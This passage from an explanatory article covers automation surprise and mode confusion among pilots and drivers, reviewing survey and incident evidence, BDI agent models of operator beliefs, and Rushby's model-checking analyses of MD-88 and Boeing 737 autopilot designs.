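# Automation surprise and belief-based agent models of human operators

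## What automation surprise is, and what it means to model an operator's beliefs

An automation surprise is an action, or a failure to act, by an automated system that its operator did not expect. For example, an airliner might stay level at the point where its crew had programmed it to descend, or a car might accelerate on an exit ramp because the driver forgot that cruise control was still on. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such events mostly in airline cockpits, where crews spend much of a flight supervising computers, but they also happen to people who drive cars, fly drones or work with robots.

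Automation surprise usually comes from an operator's false belief about what the machine is doing. Some researchers therefore build computer models that store a simulated operator's beliefs about the machine separately from the machine's actual state. They use these models to reconstruct accidents and to look for problems in a design before anyone has flown or driven it.

Automation surprise comes late in the sequence of events that Woods and Sarter (1998) describe in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. First, a gap opens between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it will actually do. A wrong entry can cause this, as can a change the system makes on its own. The crew carries on and usually learns of the gap from the aircraft's movement, for example when it climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off. The cockpit displays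 had the information earlier, but crews generally did not notice it. By the time the aircraft does something unexpected, there may be little room left to recover.

### Modes, mental models and awareness

A mode is a setting of an automated system that determines how it responds to inputs and events. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. If someone presses "VCR" to start a film and then presses "mute", nothing happens, because in VCR mode the remote does not send commands to the television.

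Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes a system is in one mode while it is in another. Degani described an example from his own driving. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and by the time he reached his exit he had forgotten the cruise control. He lifted his foot to coast down the ramp, but when the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it ran into an empty intersection. Andre and Degani's analysis found that the switches looked the same whether the system was merely switched on or was engaged and waiting for the speed to drop. A driver who knew the design perfectly but had forgotten setting the cruise control could not have told from the controls what the car would do.

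*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) classes mode confusion as a type of automation surprise. It is useful to distinguish the two, because the confusion is a state of belief and the surprise is an event. Degani was already confused when he lifted his foot, but he wasn't surprised until the car jolted forward. Mode error is the action in between, when the operator does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Woods and Sarter insist that mode error is neither simply human error nor machine failure, since it requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

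A mental model is the operator's understanding of how the system works, used to predict what the system will do next. According to Rushby and colleagues, studies of cognition indicate that these models tend to be fairly simple and that researchers can represent them as state machines, which are sets of states together with the events that move the system from one state to another. Even a good mental model is not enough, because Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* describes it as a framework that the pilot must keep filling with current information. According to Mauro, the two main causes of surprise are inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state, though researchers dispute how much each contributes.

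Situation awareness is a wider notion that covers what an operator perceives, understands and anticipates about the current situation. For a pilot, this includes the weather and other traffic as well as the autopilot's mode. Workload is the demand that perceiving, deciding and handling several tasks places on an operator at a given time. It matters here because a busy operator is more likely to miss a signal. Woods and Sarter observe that operators need to monitor and communicate more as problems mount and the pace increases, so the extra work of dealing with a computer tends to come when they are already busiest.

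Automation bias is easy to mistake for automation surprise. It is the tendency to accept what an automated aid recommends, or to assume that all is well because it has raised no alarm, without checking for oneself. A driver who follows a navigation app down a flooded road shows automation bias, even if the app did nothing unexpected. The bias can make a surprise more likely, because someone who trusts a system too readily has less reason to glance at its status light.

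Automation surprise also differs from plain equipment failure. A burst tyre is unexpected, but it is a part that has stopped working as designed, whereas in many automation surprises the equipment is working correctly. Woods and Sarter report that designers, when confronted with a breakdown between crew and automation, would answer that the system had "performed as designed". The distinction is not sharp. An autopilot can correct for ice or engine trouble that makes one wing lift less than the other, and the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. They then have to deal with the failure and the surprise at once.

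### From Bainbridge to the glass cockpit

Doubts about cockpit automation go back at least to 1980, when Wiener and Curry wrote in *Flight-Deck Automation* that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a function but whether they should. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which drew on process plants. She argued that a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove him still leaves him the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

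People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happened. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use and because operators need time to build the picture of the process that they work from. That picture consists of predictions and decisions already made rather than raw readings. Operators of manual plants would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. This is close to what later writers call a loss of situation awareness.

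In the years that followed, airlines introduced "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose screens and flight computers let a crew program most of a flight in advance. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, with mixed feelings about what automation did to workload and errors. Woods and Sarter later extended Wiener's list of the questions that pilots asked when they described incidents:

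- What is it doing now?
- What will it do next?
- How did I get into this mode?
- Why did it do this?

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with operators who must take over in abnormal conditions. In an automation surprise, the machine may be working normally, but the pilots don't know what state it is in, how it got there or what it will do next. By 1997 the subject had its own handbook chapter, *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). That same year, Andre and Degani called the term commonly used but ill-defined. Woods and Sarter helped clarify it by identifying the conditions under which surprises are most likely: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

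### A driver with a stale belief

In an agent model, a fact is the actual value of something in the simulated world, and a belief is the value an agent thinks it has. The following invented example shows why a modeller needs both. A driver uses lane keeping, a system that steers the car to keep it between the lane markings. Each tick is one step of simulated time.

| Tick | Fact: lane keeping is | Driver believes it is | What happens |
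|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | on | The driver presses the button and sees a green icon light up. |
| 1 | off | on | The camera loses the worn markings and the system switches itself off. The icon turns grey, without a sound, while the driver is checking a mirror. |
| 2 | off | on | The driver looks back at the road. The road is straight and so is the car's path. |
| 3 | off | on | A left-hand bend begins. The driver lets go of the wheel to open a bottle of water. |
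| 4 | off | on, until the car fails to turn | The car runs straight on towards the edge line. The driver is startled and grabs the wheel. |

The driver misses the signal at tick 1, so at tick 2 the driver's belief is out of date. In such a model, an agent keeps a belief until it perceives or infers something that replaces it, and nothing on a straight road does. At tick 3 the driver lets go of the wheel, which is the wrong action but a sensible one given that belief, and at tick 4 the driver is surprised.

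Let *m*(t) be the actual mode at tick t and *b*(t) the mode the driver believes the car to be in. The driver has mode confusion whenever *b*(t) ≠ *m*(t), which here lasts from tick 1 until the driver realizes which mode the car is in. The driver uses a mental model to predict from *b*(t) how the car will move, and a surprise occurs when the driver observes something that contradicts the prediction. Either can occur without the other. If the driver had kept both hands on the wheel and steered through the bend, they would have been confused about the mode but not surprised. A driver who rightly believes that lane keeping is on, but does not know that it steers too gently for a tight bend, will be surprised without any mode confusion, because their mental model is wrong.

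A surprised driver also knows only that some belief was wrong, and still has to work out which one. A driver who concluded at tick 4 that lane keeping was on but malfunctioning might press the button to switch it off, which would actually turn it on.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

The driver in the example also has goals, such as drinking some water and staying on the road, and a plan for pursuing them. A common way to model such a driver is as a BDI agent, a software agent that computes its behaviour from its beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted).

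The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that people are planning creatures, who settle in advance what they will do and then let the plan guide them. He therefore rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that an intention is just a suitable combination of desires and beliefs. He gives the example of a man who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows that he cannot do both. The man can rationally want both but not intend both, because intentions have to fit with each other and with his beliefs if they are to coordinate action. In his later book, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans.

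For a computer scientist the attraction of plans is that they save thought. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, outlined an architecture for an agent with limited capacity to reason, in which plans serve largely to limit how much further reasoning it has to do. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, turned the theory into a formal logic, giving intention equal standing with belief and desire. Their later paper, Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, sets out the program loop. In each cycle the agent:

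1. reads a queue of events and generates options from it
2. selects some of the options and adds them to its intentions
3. carries out any action that is now due
4. collects new events from outside
5. drops the goals and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system built this way, called OASIS, which was then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, and up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. The agent that set the landing order did not start again with every shift in the wind. It kept its chosen order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time. The same persistence in a person helps explain tick 3. The driver keeps a plan as long as the driver holds the belief it is based on, and the grey icon never entered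 the driver's queue of events.

Rao and Georgeff separate belief from knowledge. An agent's beliefs need only give the likely state of the world, and they can be wrong if, say, a sensor is less accurate than the programmer assumed. Their logic, a standard system called KD45, allows false beliefs because it omits the axiom, usual in logics of knowledge, that whatever the agent holds to be true is true. In KD45, an agent still cannot believe both a statement and its negation, and it has correct beliefs about what it does and does not believe.

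Someone modelling an operator wants to explain false beliefs, whereas someone building an air-traffic system wants to keep them rare. Suppose the simulated driver follows the rule "if lane keeping is off, hold the wheel". If the program tests that condition against the fact, the driver holds the wheel at tick 3 and the model can never produce the surprise, but if it tests the condition against the driver's false belief that lane keeping is on, the driver lets go. Brahms, a language and simulator that NASA has used to model people at work, keeps each agent's beliefs separate from the facts. The modeller needs the simulated operator to go wrong where a real one would, which has to be checked against evidence. This doesn't require that people really think in a five-step loop.

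### Searching instead of simulating

A simulation follows one course of events at a time. If the switch-off, the mirror check and the bend can each fall on any of ten ticks, there are 1,000 possible timings, and twenty runs with random timings will try at most twenty of them. Model checking is an automatic search through all the behaviours of a model for one that violates a stated property, such as "the driver never lets go of the wheel while lane keeping is off". In its simplest form, the program starts from the initial state and works out every state that can follow, until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it can report the sequence of events that led there. Rushby and colleagues note that such tools can cover many millions of states in a reasonable time, and theirs took a fraction of a second to find a known altitude surprise from a simulator study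 of the MD-88 airliner. But the search covers only what the modeller put in. If the lane-keeping model has no rule by which worn markings switch the system off, the checker won't find violations with that cause, even though they can still make the real car run wide at the bend.

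## Why operators are surprised: evidence from pilots

A model covers only what its modeller puts in, so modellers need to know what causes surprises in real cockpits. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, who have answered surveys, filed incident reports and tried to explain surprising events on paper.

### How often surprises happen and how serious they are

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experiences about three automation surprises a year. The median respondent flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. The researchers conveyed what they meant by a surprise by asking about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

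Most of these surprises were minor. Fewer than one in ten put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, which draws on the same survey, quote a pilot who described how the aircraft may turn back towards the point where the approach begins if the crew programs a new approach while already flying one. The pilot understood why, but said that "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

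These figures depend on memory and on who chose to answer. Still, they are more useful for this purpose than earlier surveys that concentrated on attitudes. Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999), for example, includes a study that followed about 100 pilots at Continental Airlines as they moved to the Boeing 757. They were generally positive about automation, but their attitudes don't show how often it surprised them.

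Two newer surveys report much higher figures, but for a much broader question. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) found that 91% of 239 pilots at a large European airline had been startled or surprised in flight at some point. *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations* (Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 96% of 234 helicopter pilots. These figures include startle, a reflex that a bang or a lightning strike can trigger without any automation being involved. Of the 207 particular events the helicopter pilots described, only 19 (9%) were automation surprises, while 30 were bird strikes. The largest group, 44 events, had no clear cause.

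### What sets them off

*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) is the most detailed source on the events that lead up to a surprise. Trippe and Mauro searched NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database, for reports that airline crews filed in 2012 and that mentioned automation or one of its components. Of the 558 reports they found, 234 described a surprise. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes the database's reports as voluntary and confidential, so the counts show what kinds of surprise crews chose to report and cannot be converted into a rate per flight.

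Trippe and Mauro coded each report as a chain of events. In a typical chain, an air traffic controller changes the route, the pilots make a mistake entering the change into the flight computer, and the aircraft later veers off the course they expected. The analysts could identify what led to the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of these (66%), it was something the pilots had done, though they had rarely acted unprompted. In 73 of the 140, they were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem.

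About 55% of the surprises came during arrival and approach, compared with 13% in cruise. Controllers issue many instructions during arrival and approach, and crews reprogram the aircraft to follow them, which helps explain the difference. Trippe and Mauro add that this heavy use of the automation also exposes problems that had been dormant since earlier in the flight.

In 149 of the 234 cases (64%), the aircraft's speed, altitude or path had changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. This fits the sequence Woods and Sarter described.

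### Wrong models, missing information and bad data

Mauro attributes surprise mainly to inadequate mental models and inadequate information. Trippe and Mauro point out that information can be inadequate because the pilot misses or misreads the data, or because the data are false. A modeller would represent these three causes in different parts of an agent model. A wrong mental model is a faulty rule for predicting what the machine will do, missing information is a change that the agent never perceives, and bad data is a false reading that the agent perceives correctly.

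In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested mental models directly. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and asked what had caused each one. The researchers could use 178 of the questionnaires. All 178 pilots explained the take-off event, and 89 explained each of the others. The table gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

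| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the line to the runway, then came back to it from the other side | It approached the beam too fast, too close in or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a new, lower altitude | It had already begun to capture the old altitude and was ignoring new inputs | 49% |
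| Climbed straight ahead after take-off when the pilot commanded a turn | The system does not release its hold on the take-off track until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
| Held its heading and did not join the approach to a new runway | The change of runway left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| Missed the required altitudes on a correctly programmed descent | Its position, height and speed made them unattainable, which the computer does not always announce | 21% |

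The pilots did best on the radio beam, a problem that a human flying by hand would also face. They did worst where the answer depended on calculations that the flight computer does not display. Captains had on average more than four times the flying hours of first officers, but neither rank nor hours predicted how well a pilot did. This seems at odds with the Dutch finding that experienced pilots are surprised less often. Perhaps pilots learn from experience what the automation tends to do, but not why. The test was easier than real life because the pilots were on the ground, reading about the events, and knew that there was something to explain.

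The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US government and industry, had also reported poor understanding among pilots in *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008). Its reviewers assembled 480 incident and accident reports from US airlines and studied 50 recent ones in detail. In nearly all of the 50, the crew either misunderstood the automation's behaviour or did not know which inputs would correct the problem, and in all of them the crew failed to get the aircraft back on its intended path in good time. The team blamed inadequate training and knowledge, together with automation that was unexpectedly incompatible with the flying the pilots had to do. But it had picked the 50 because they concerned mode awareness and the management of speed and height, so the high rate of confusion is unsurprising.

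The same review compared the cases with the automation policies of 16 airlines. The most common policy was for pilots to use whichever level of automation best supported the task, which gives little guidance to a pilot who does not know what the automation is doing. Crews who switched levels without understanding the problem often made it worse. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team recommended that confused pilots return to a more direct level of control, and if necessary fly by hand, until the aircraft did what they wanted. In Trippe and Mauro's broader sample, crews recovered with some automation still on in 110 of the 200 cases where the analysts could tell.

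Pilots who understand the automation well can still be surprised by it when they lack information. In many of Trippe and Mauro's reports, the automation did what the crew had programmed, but the crew had made a programming mistake without realizing it. Typical displays do not clearly show the programmed path, so the crew may not notice such a mistake until the aircraft is well off course.

Bad data and failing equipment account for fewer of the reports. The autoflight system or another technical system apparently triggered 24% of the surprises whose source the analysts could identify, including eight of the ten in which the autopilot disconnected itself. A sensor fault can also cause trouble without a warning such as a disconnection. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, covers a briefing by a US committee on the safety of private and other non-airline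 flying. The committee warned in November 2026 that an autopilot can hide faulty sensor inputs and fuel imbalance as well as ice.

None of these studies can show what share of surprises each cause produces. Trippe and Mauro coded who or what set off an event, not which belief was wrong. A pilot who enters the wrong altitude may have slipped, or may have misunderstood what the entry would do. The reports also rarely contained enough information to confirm that a component had failed.

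### Overtrust or sensemaking?

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of why surprises happen. One is Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model of complacency and automation bias. In this model, an operator who has seen the automation work reliably comes to trust it too much and checks it less. With nothing to contradict that trust, the habit of checking less strengthens until the operator loses track of the situation. De Boer and Dekker call the model normative because it assumes an optimal way to allocate attention, against which a researcher can judge the operator. The natural remedy is to make operators less prone to complacency.

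The other explanation comes from Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), who describe flying as continuous sensemaking. Pilots use their current understanding of the situation, or frame, to interpret what they see and anticipate what comes next. They are surprised when they realize that the frame no longer fits, and they then have to revise or replace it. Researchers in this tradition treat the crew and the automation as a single cognitive system, so they look for the causes of surprise in how its parts coordinate. The natural remedy is to improve that coordination and train pilots to handle ambiguous situations.

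On this view, most surprises are a normal part of flying, though some are dangerous. Vlaskamp and colleagues note that pilots usually resolve the mismatch quickly, but that a pilot under stress may cling to the wrong frame and stop looking for other information. They list the 2009 crash of Air France 447 among the accidents to which startle and surprise contributed.

The two explanations overlap a good deal. Both can accommodate the finding, from eye-tracking studies among others, that pilots sometimes look at a display without taking in what it shows. De Boer and Dekker therefore picked out three points on which they thought the explanations disagreed, and used four of the survey's questions to test them. Two of the four dealt with causes, one for the pilot's latest surprise and one for surprises in general. The table gives the answers about the latest surprise:

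| Question | Answer expected from overtrust | Answer expected from sensemaking | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce your trust in the system? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a score in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered it? | An alerting system or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alerting system, 5% a colleague |
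| What caused it? | Too much trust, or poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% included a system malfunction among the causes |

They concluded that the answers favoured sensemaking on all three. The test is weaker than that makes it sound.

The trust question is the least decisive. A pilot with thousands of hours has probably been surprised many times, so one more might not change their trust much. Under the overtrust model, a single contradiction *may* reduce trust considerably, but it need not. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that researchers have found no strong link between how much people say they trust a system and how poorly they monitor it.

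Findings about how surprises are discovered depend heavily on which surprises a study collects. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, air traffic controllers spotted the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20% of cases, and they spotted it first in 63% of course deviations. In the Dutch survey, controllers discovered none. People asked to remember a surprise tend to recall one they noticed themselves. The incident reports probably overrepresent discoveries by controllers, because a pilot has more reason to report a deviation that a controller has seen.

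The question about causes is the most informative, but its most common answer, a system malfunction, fits neither explanation. De Boer and Dekker count it as evidence of misunderstanding because certified aircraft systems seldom fail. They may well be right about many cases. For instance, pilots often complain that flight computers "drop" waypoints from the route, but Trippe and Mauro traced all 11 such cases with a known source to the pilots' own actions. However, De Boer and Dekker did not check whether the malfunctions reported in their survey were real, and the answers clearly favor the sensemaking explanation only if most were not.

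Pilots blamed overtrust in 38 cases and poor situation awareness in 25. The paper gives these as 12% and 8%, but those are shares of all 315 reasons that pilots gave, whereas the 63% is a share of the 180 surprises. As shares of the surprises, they are 21% and 14%. Lack of knowledge was at 19%, apparently also as a share of the surprises, so pilots seem to have blamed overtrust about as often as lack of knowledge. When the survey asked about surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher than overtrust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale. Complacency is also hard to report, since complacent pilots may not know that they were complacent.

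The survey gives good reason to think that most surprises are ordinary events that pilots notice and sort out themselves. But it doesn't rule out inattention as a significant cause. A pilot could stop checking the mode display because they trust the automation too much, notice the aircraft doing something odd, and then revise their frame as Rankin and colleagues describe.

### The problem of hindsight

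The overtrust explanation is convenient for modellers. If there is a correct picture of the situation that the operator ought to have, a program can store that picture as facts and the operator's picture as beliefs, then count every difference between them as a failure of awareness.

Dekker belongs to a school of safety research, known as the "New View", that objects to this. Its members regard human error as a symptom of problems in the wider system. In their view, attributing an error to "complacency" or "loss of situational awareness" blames the operator without explaining anything. Hindsight is part of the problem. An investigator who knows how a flight ended also knows which of the many cockpit indications turned out to matter, and can easily conclude that the crew should have noticed them, even though the crew did not know how the flight would end.

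In the lane-keeping example, the driver was checking a mirror, as good drivers do, when the icon turned grey. Someone who knows that the car later ran wide will say the driver should have been looking at the icon. If a motorcycle had been overtaking instead, the same person would have praised the mirror check. Hindsight can also distort operators' own accounts, and Vlaskamp and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about pilots' recollections of their surprises.

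Modellers can reasonably reply that they are recording a difference between the driver's belief and the simulated world, without treating it as a fault. In the simulation, the driver believed lane keeping was on when it was off, whatever anyone thinks the driver should have known. Because the simulated driver acts on beliefs, the modeller also has to work out what the driver had seen and why letting go of the wheel seemed reasonable, which is much the same explanation that proponents of the New View ask for.

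A modeller who wants a standard can set it in advance. Mauro and colleagues list what a pilot needs to understand about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it will do once it reaches them or fails to. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team adds questions that pilots should keep in mind whenever they give the automation a command, such as which mode they have engaged and which they have armed to come next. These standards apply to every flight, so a modeller can run the same simulated crew through hundreds of uneventful flights and count how often it falls short. If the crew falls short on most of these flights without harm, the shortfall alone cannot explain an accident.

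This reply works better for a new design than for a past accident. Someone who models an accident has usually read the investigation, and tends to include the displays and events that the investigators found important and leave out the dozens of others that competed for the crew's attention. The simulated crew then faces an easier task than the real one did, and its mistakes look less excusable. Setting the standard in advance doesn't correct this, so the modeller also has to include those distractions.

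## Comparing the operator's mental model with the machine's behaviour

A modeller can have a program try every possible sequence of events instead of scripting an accident. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses two state machines, one describing the automation and the other describing what the operator thinks the automation is doing. Both receive the same events, such as a button press or the aircraft nearing its target altitude, and a model checker searches for a sequence after which their states no longer match.

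In the lane-keeping example, the first machine computes the actual mode *m*(t) and the second computes the driver's belief *b*(t). Operators usually have a mental model simpler than the full design, so the analyst writes a translation *h* that groups the machine's states into the ones the operator distinguishes. The checker then looks for reachable points where *b*(t) ≠ *h*(*m*(t)). Each mismatch is a potential surprise, and the checker prints the steps that lead to it.

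### The MD-88 and the lost capture

Rushby's main example comes from a study that Everett Palmer of NASA reported, in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The example is one of five cases in which an aircraft strayed from its altitude.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines whether the aircraft climbs at a fixed vertical speed, climbs at whatever rate keeps a chosen airspeed, or holds its altitude. The pilot can also arm a capture, which makes the aircraft level off at the altitude set on a dial. Without an armed capture, the aircraft keeps climbing. With one armed, the autopilot switches by itself near the set altitude to another pitch mode, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This switch also disarms the capture.

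The crew had abandoned a landing, levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to the mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered altitude capture mode (ALT CAP). A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode with altitude capture no longer armed, so it would not level off at 5,000 feet. At that altitude the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding.

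The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. The only sign that the climb no longer had a limit was that "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the mode display. A tenth of a second was too short for anyone to read that and stop a hand that was already moving.

Rushby gives the pilot a simple mental model. The pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. This needs a single yes-or-no variable. The autopilot's machine has two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. The two machines agree when

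*pilot believes capture is on* = (*capture is armed* or *pitch mode is ALT CAP*).

The table runs the captain's flight through both machines.

| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Capture armed? | Capture on, in fact? | Capture on, in the mental model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is level at 2,100 feet | altitude hold | no | no | no |
| The captain sets 5,000 feet | altitude hold | yes | yes | yes |
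| The captain selects vertical speed | vertical speed | yes | yes | yes |
| The captain selects airspeed | airspeed | yes | yes | yes |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | ALT CAP | no | yes | yes |
| The captain turns the vertical speed wheel | vertical speed | no | **no** | **yes** |
| The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | vertical speed | no | no | no, because the aircraft should now be holding 5,000 feet |

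The false belief begins when the captain turns the wheel, and the surprise comes at 5,000 feet. By then the two capture columns agree again, although the aircraft is still climbing, so the checker has to compare the mental model with the machine at every step, not only at the end.

Rushby used Murφ, a search tool from Stanford University, to find a shorter version of the same scenario, in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. The search took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz Pentium II. The models had only 7 to 14 states, depending on the version, and Rushby and colleagues show that a reader can find the same mismatch by comparing two small diagrams. Rushby argues that automating the search becomes more valuable as designs grow and become harder to compare by eye.

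The models are small because Rushby left out nearly everything about the flight. They contain no altitudes, speeds or climb rates, and the simulated aircraft can reach its target altitude before it gets near it. Impossible behaviours like this can cause false alarms, which the analyst removes by adding detail. They can't hide a real disagreement between the mental model and the autopilot, because the model still includes everything the real system does. This holds only if the rules for the autopilot are right, and Rushby writes that he has no idea whether his rules match the real MD-88.

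### Testing repairs

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found this surprise by hand. They searched a specification of the autopilot for mode changes that happen without a command from the pilot, a kind of change Leveson regards as error-prone. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby added their repair to his model and then repaired what the checker found next.

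| Design | What the checker found |
|---|---|
| Original | Selecting vertical speed during ALT CAP cancels the capture, but the pilot believes it is on. |
| The capture stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold | The original problem is gone. If the pilot presses altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot now disarms the capture, but the pilot believes it is still armed. |
| As above, but pressing altitude hold leaves the capture armed | The second problem is gone. If the pilot presses the capture button again during ALT CAP, the pilot believes the capture is cancelled, but the aircraft still levels off. |
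| As above, but the capture button does nothing during ALT CAP | No disagreement in any of the 7 states. |

Leveson and Palmer had not reported the altitude hold problem, but they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals of the design. The third problem existed in a different form in the original.

The last repair is less convincing than the clean result suggests. Rushby's rule disables the button in both the autopilot and the mental model, so the simulated pilot knows that pressing it during ALT CAP has no effect, although the original mental model did not include ALT CAP. A pilot who didn't know that the autopilot ignored the press would believe the capture was cancelled, and the disagreement would return. Rushby says that the best solution is not obvious.

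He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule, called "whoops", that can flip the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. The checker found many disagreements. He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot copy the light into memory before every action. With the repaired autopilot, the pilot's belief was correct after every action. This result assumes that the pilot always looks at the light and takes in what it shows, which real pilots sometimes fail to do.

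### Where the mental model comes from

Researchers can try to identify a particular person's mental model through interviews, questionnaires or observation. This takes a lot of work, and the model may go out of date because people learn and forget. Rushby and colleagues prefer a generic model for judging a design, since one pilot's misconceptions are weak evidence of whether the design will confuse others. They take this model from the training manual, which is partly meant to give pilots a working model, or from a simple expectation, for example that pressing a button a second time should undo the first press.

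The psychologist Denis Javaux proposed two ways in which experience simplifies the mental model that pilots learn in training. In frequential simplification, they forget transitions and conditions that they rarely meet. In inferential simplification, they merge similar rules into one and lose the differences. Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, suggested writing a program to apply both processes. A designer would check the manual's model against the design, simplify the model with the program, check again, and change the design until even the simplified model predicted the system's behaviour correctly.

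Another possibility is to ask experts how much a pilot needs to know. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, describe a study that Javaux was conducting for Airbus. Seven instructors and test pilots considered the 268 possible mode transition scenarios on the A340 and rated how important it was for a pilot to know each condition, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Dropping every condition that averaged below 2.5 gave a candidate for the smallest safe mental model. For engaging both autopilots at once, for example, pilots could forget the limits on pitch and bank angle but not the airspeed limits. The experts agreed about some transitions and differed widely about others. They had also worked from memories of difficult cases, so they could have missed cases that nobody had met yet. Crow and colleagues therefore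 proposed running the reduced model through a checker to test whether it was safe.

The mental models in the published examples were cruder than any of this. *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011) describes those in the earlier autopilot studies as little more than expectations about whether the aircraft would climb or descend, and still treats mechanizing Javaux's simplifications as something that could conceivably be done. The advantage of a crude model is that if a design violates even the expectation that an aircraft told to descend will not climb, the pilot's other beliefs hardly matter.

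### Designs that no mental model can follow

Rushby used this point to shift attention from the pilot to the designer. In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, he argued that most surprises in the literature come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", rather than from an operator's peculiar misconception.

Rushby's best example, in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001), is the Boeing 737's autopilot, which he analysed from published descriptions. In the example, the aircraft is climbing towards 27,000 feet at a fixed vertical speed, and the autopilot begins its capture at 25,000 feet. At 26,000 feet the pilot dials in a new altitude. Rushby tested two mental models. In the first, a guess from everyday experience, the aircraft always goes to the altitude on the dial. In the second, which follows the training manual,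 changing the altitude during a capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode, so the aircraft levels off only if the new altitude is still ahead of it.

| New altitude | What the aircraft does | Everyday model | Manual's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,500 feet | Climbs and levels off there | right | right |
| 25,500 feet | Turns back, descends and levels off there | right | wrong, since it predicts an endless climb |
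| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit | wrong, since it predicts a descent | right |

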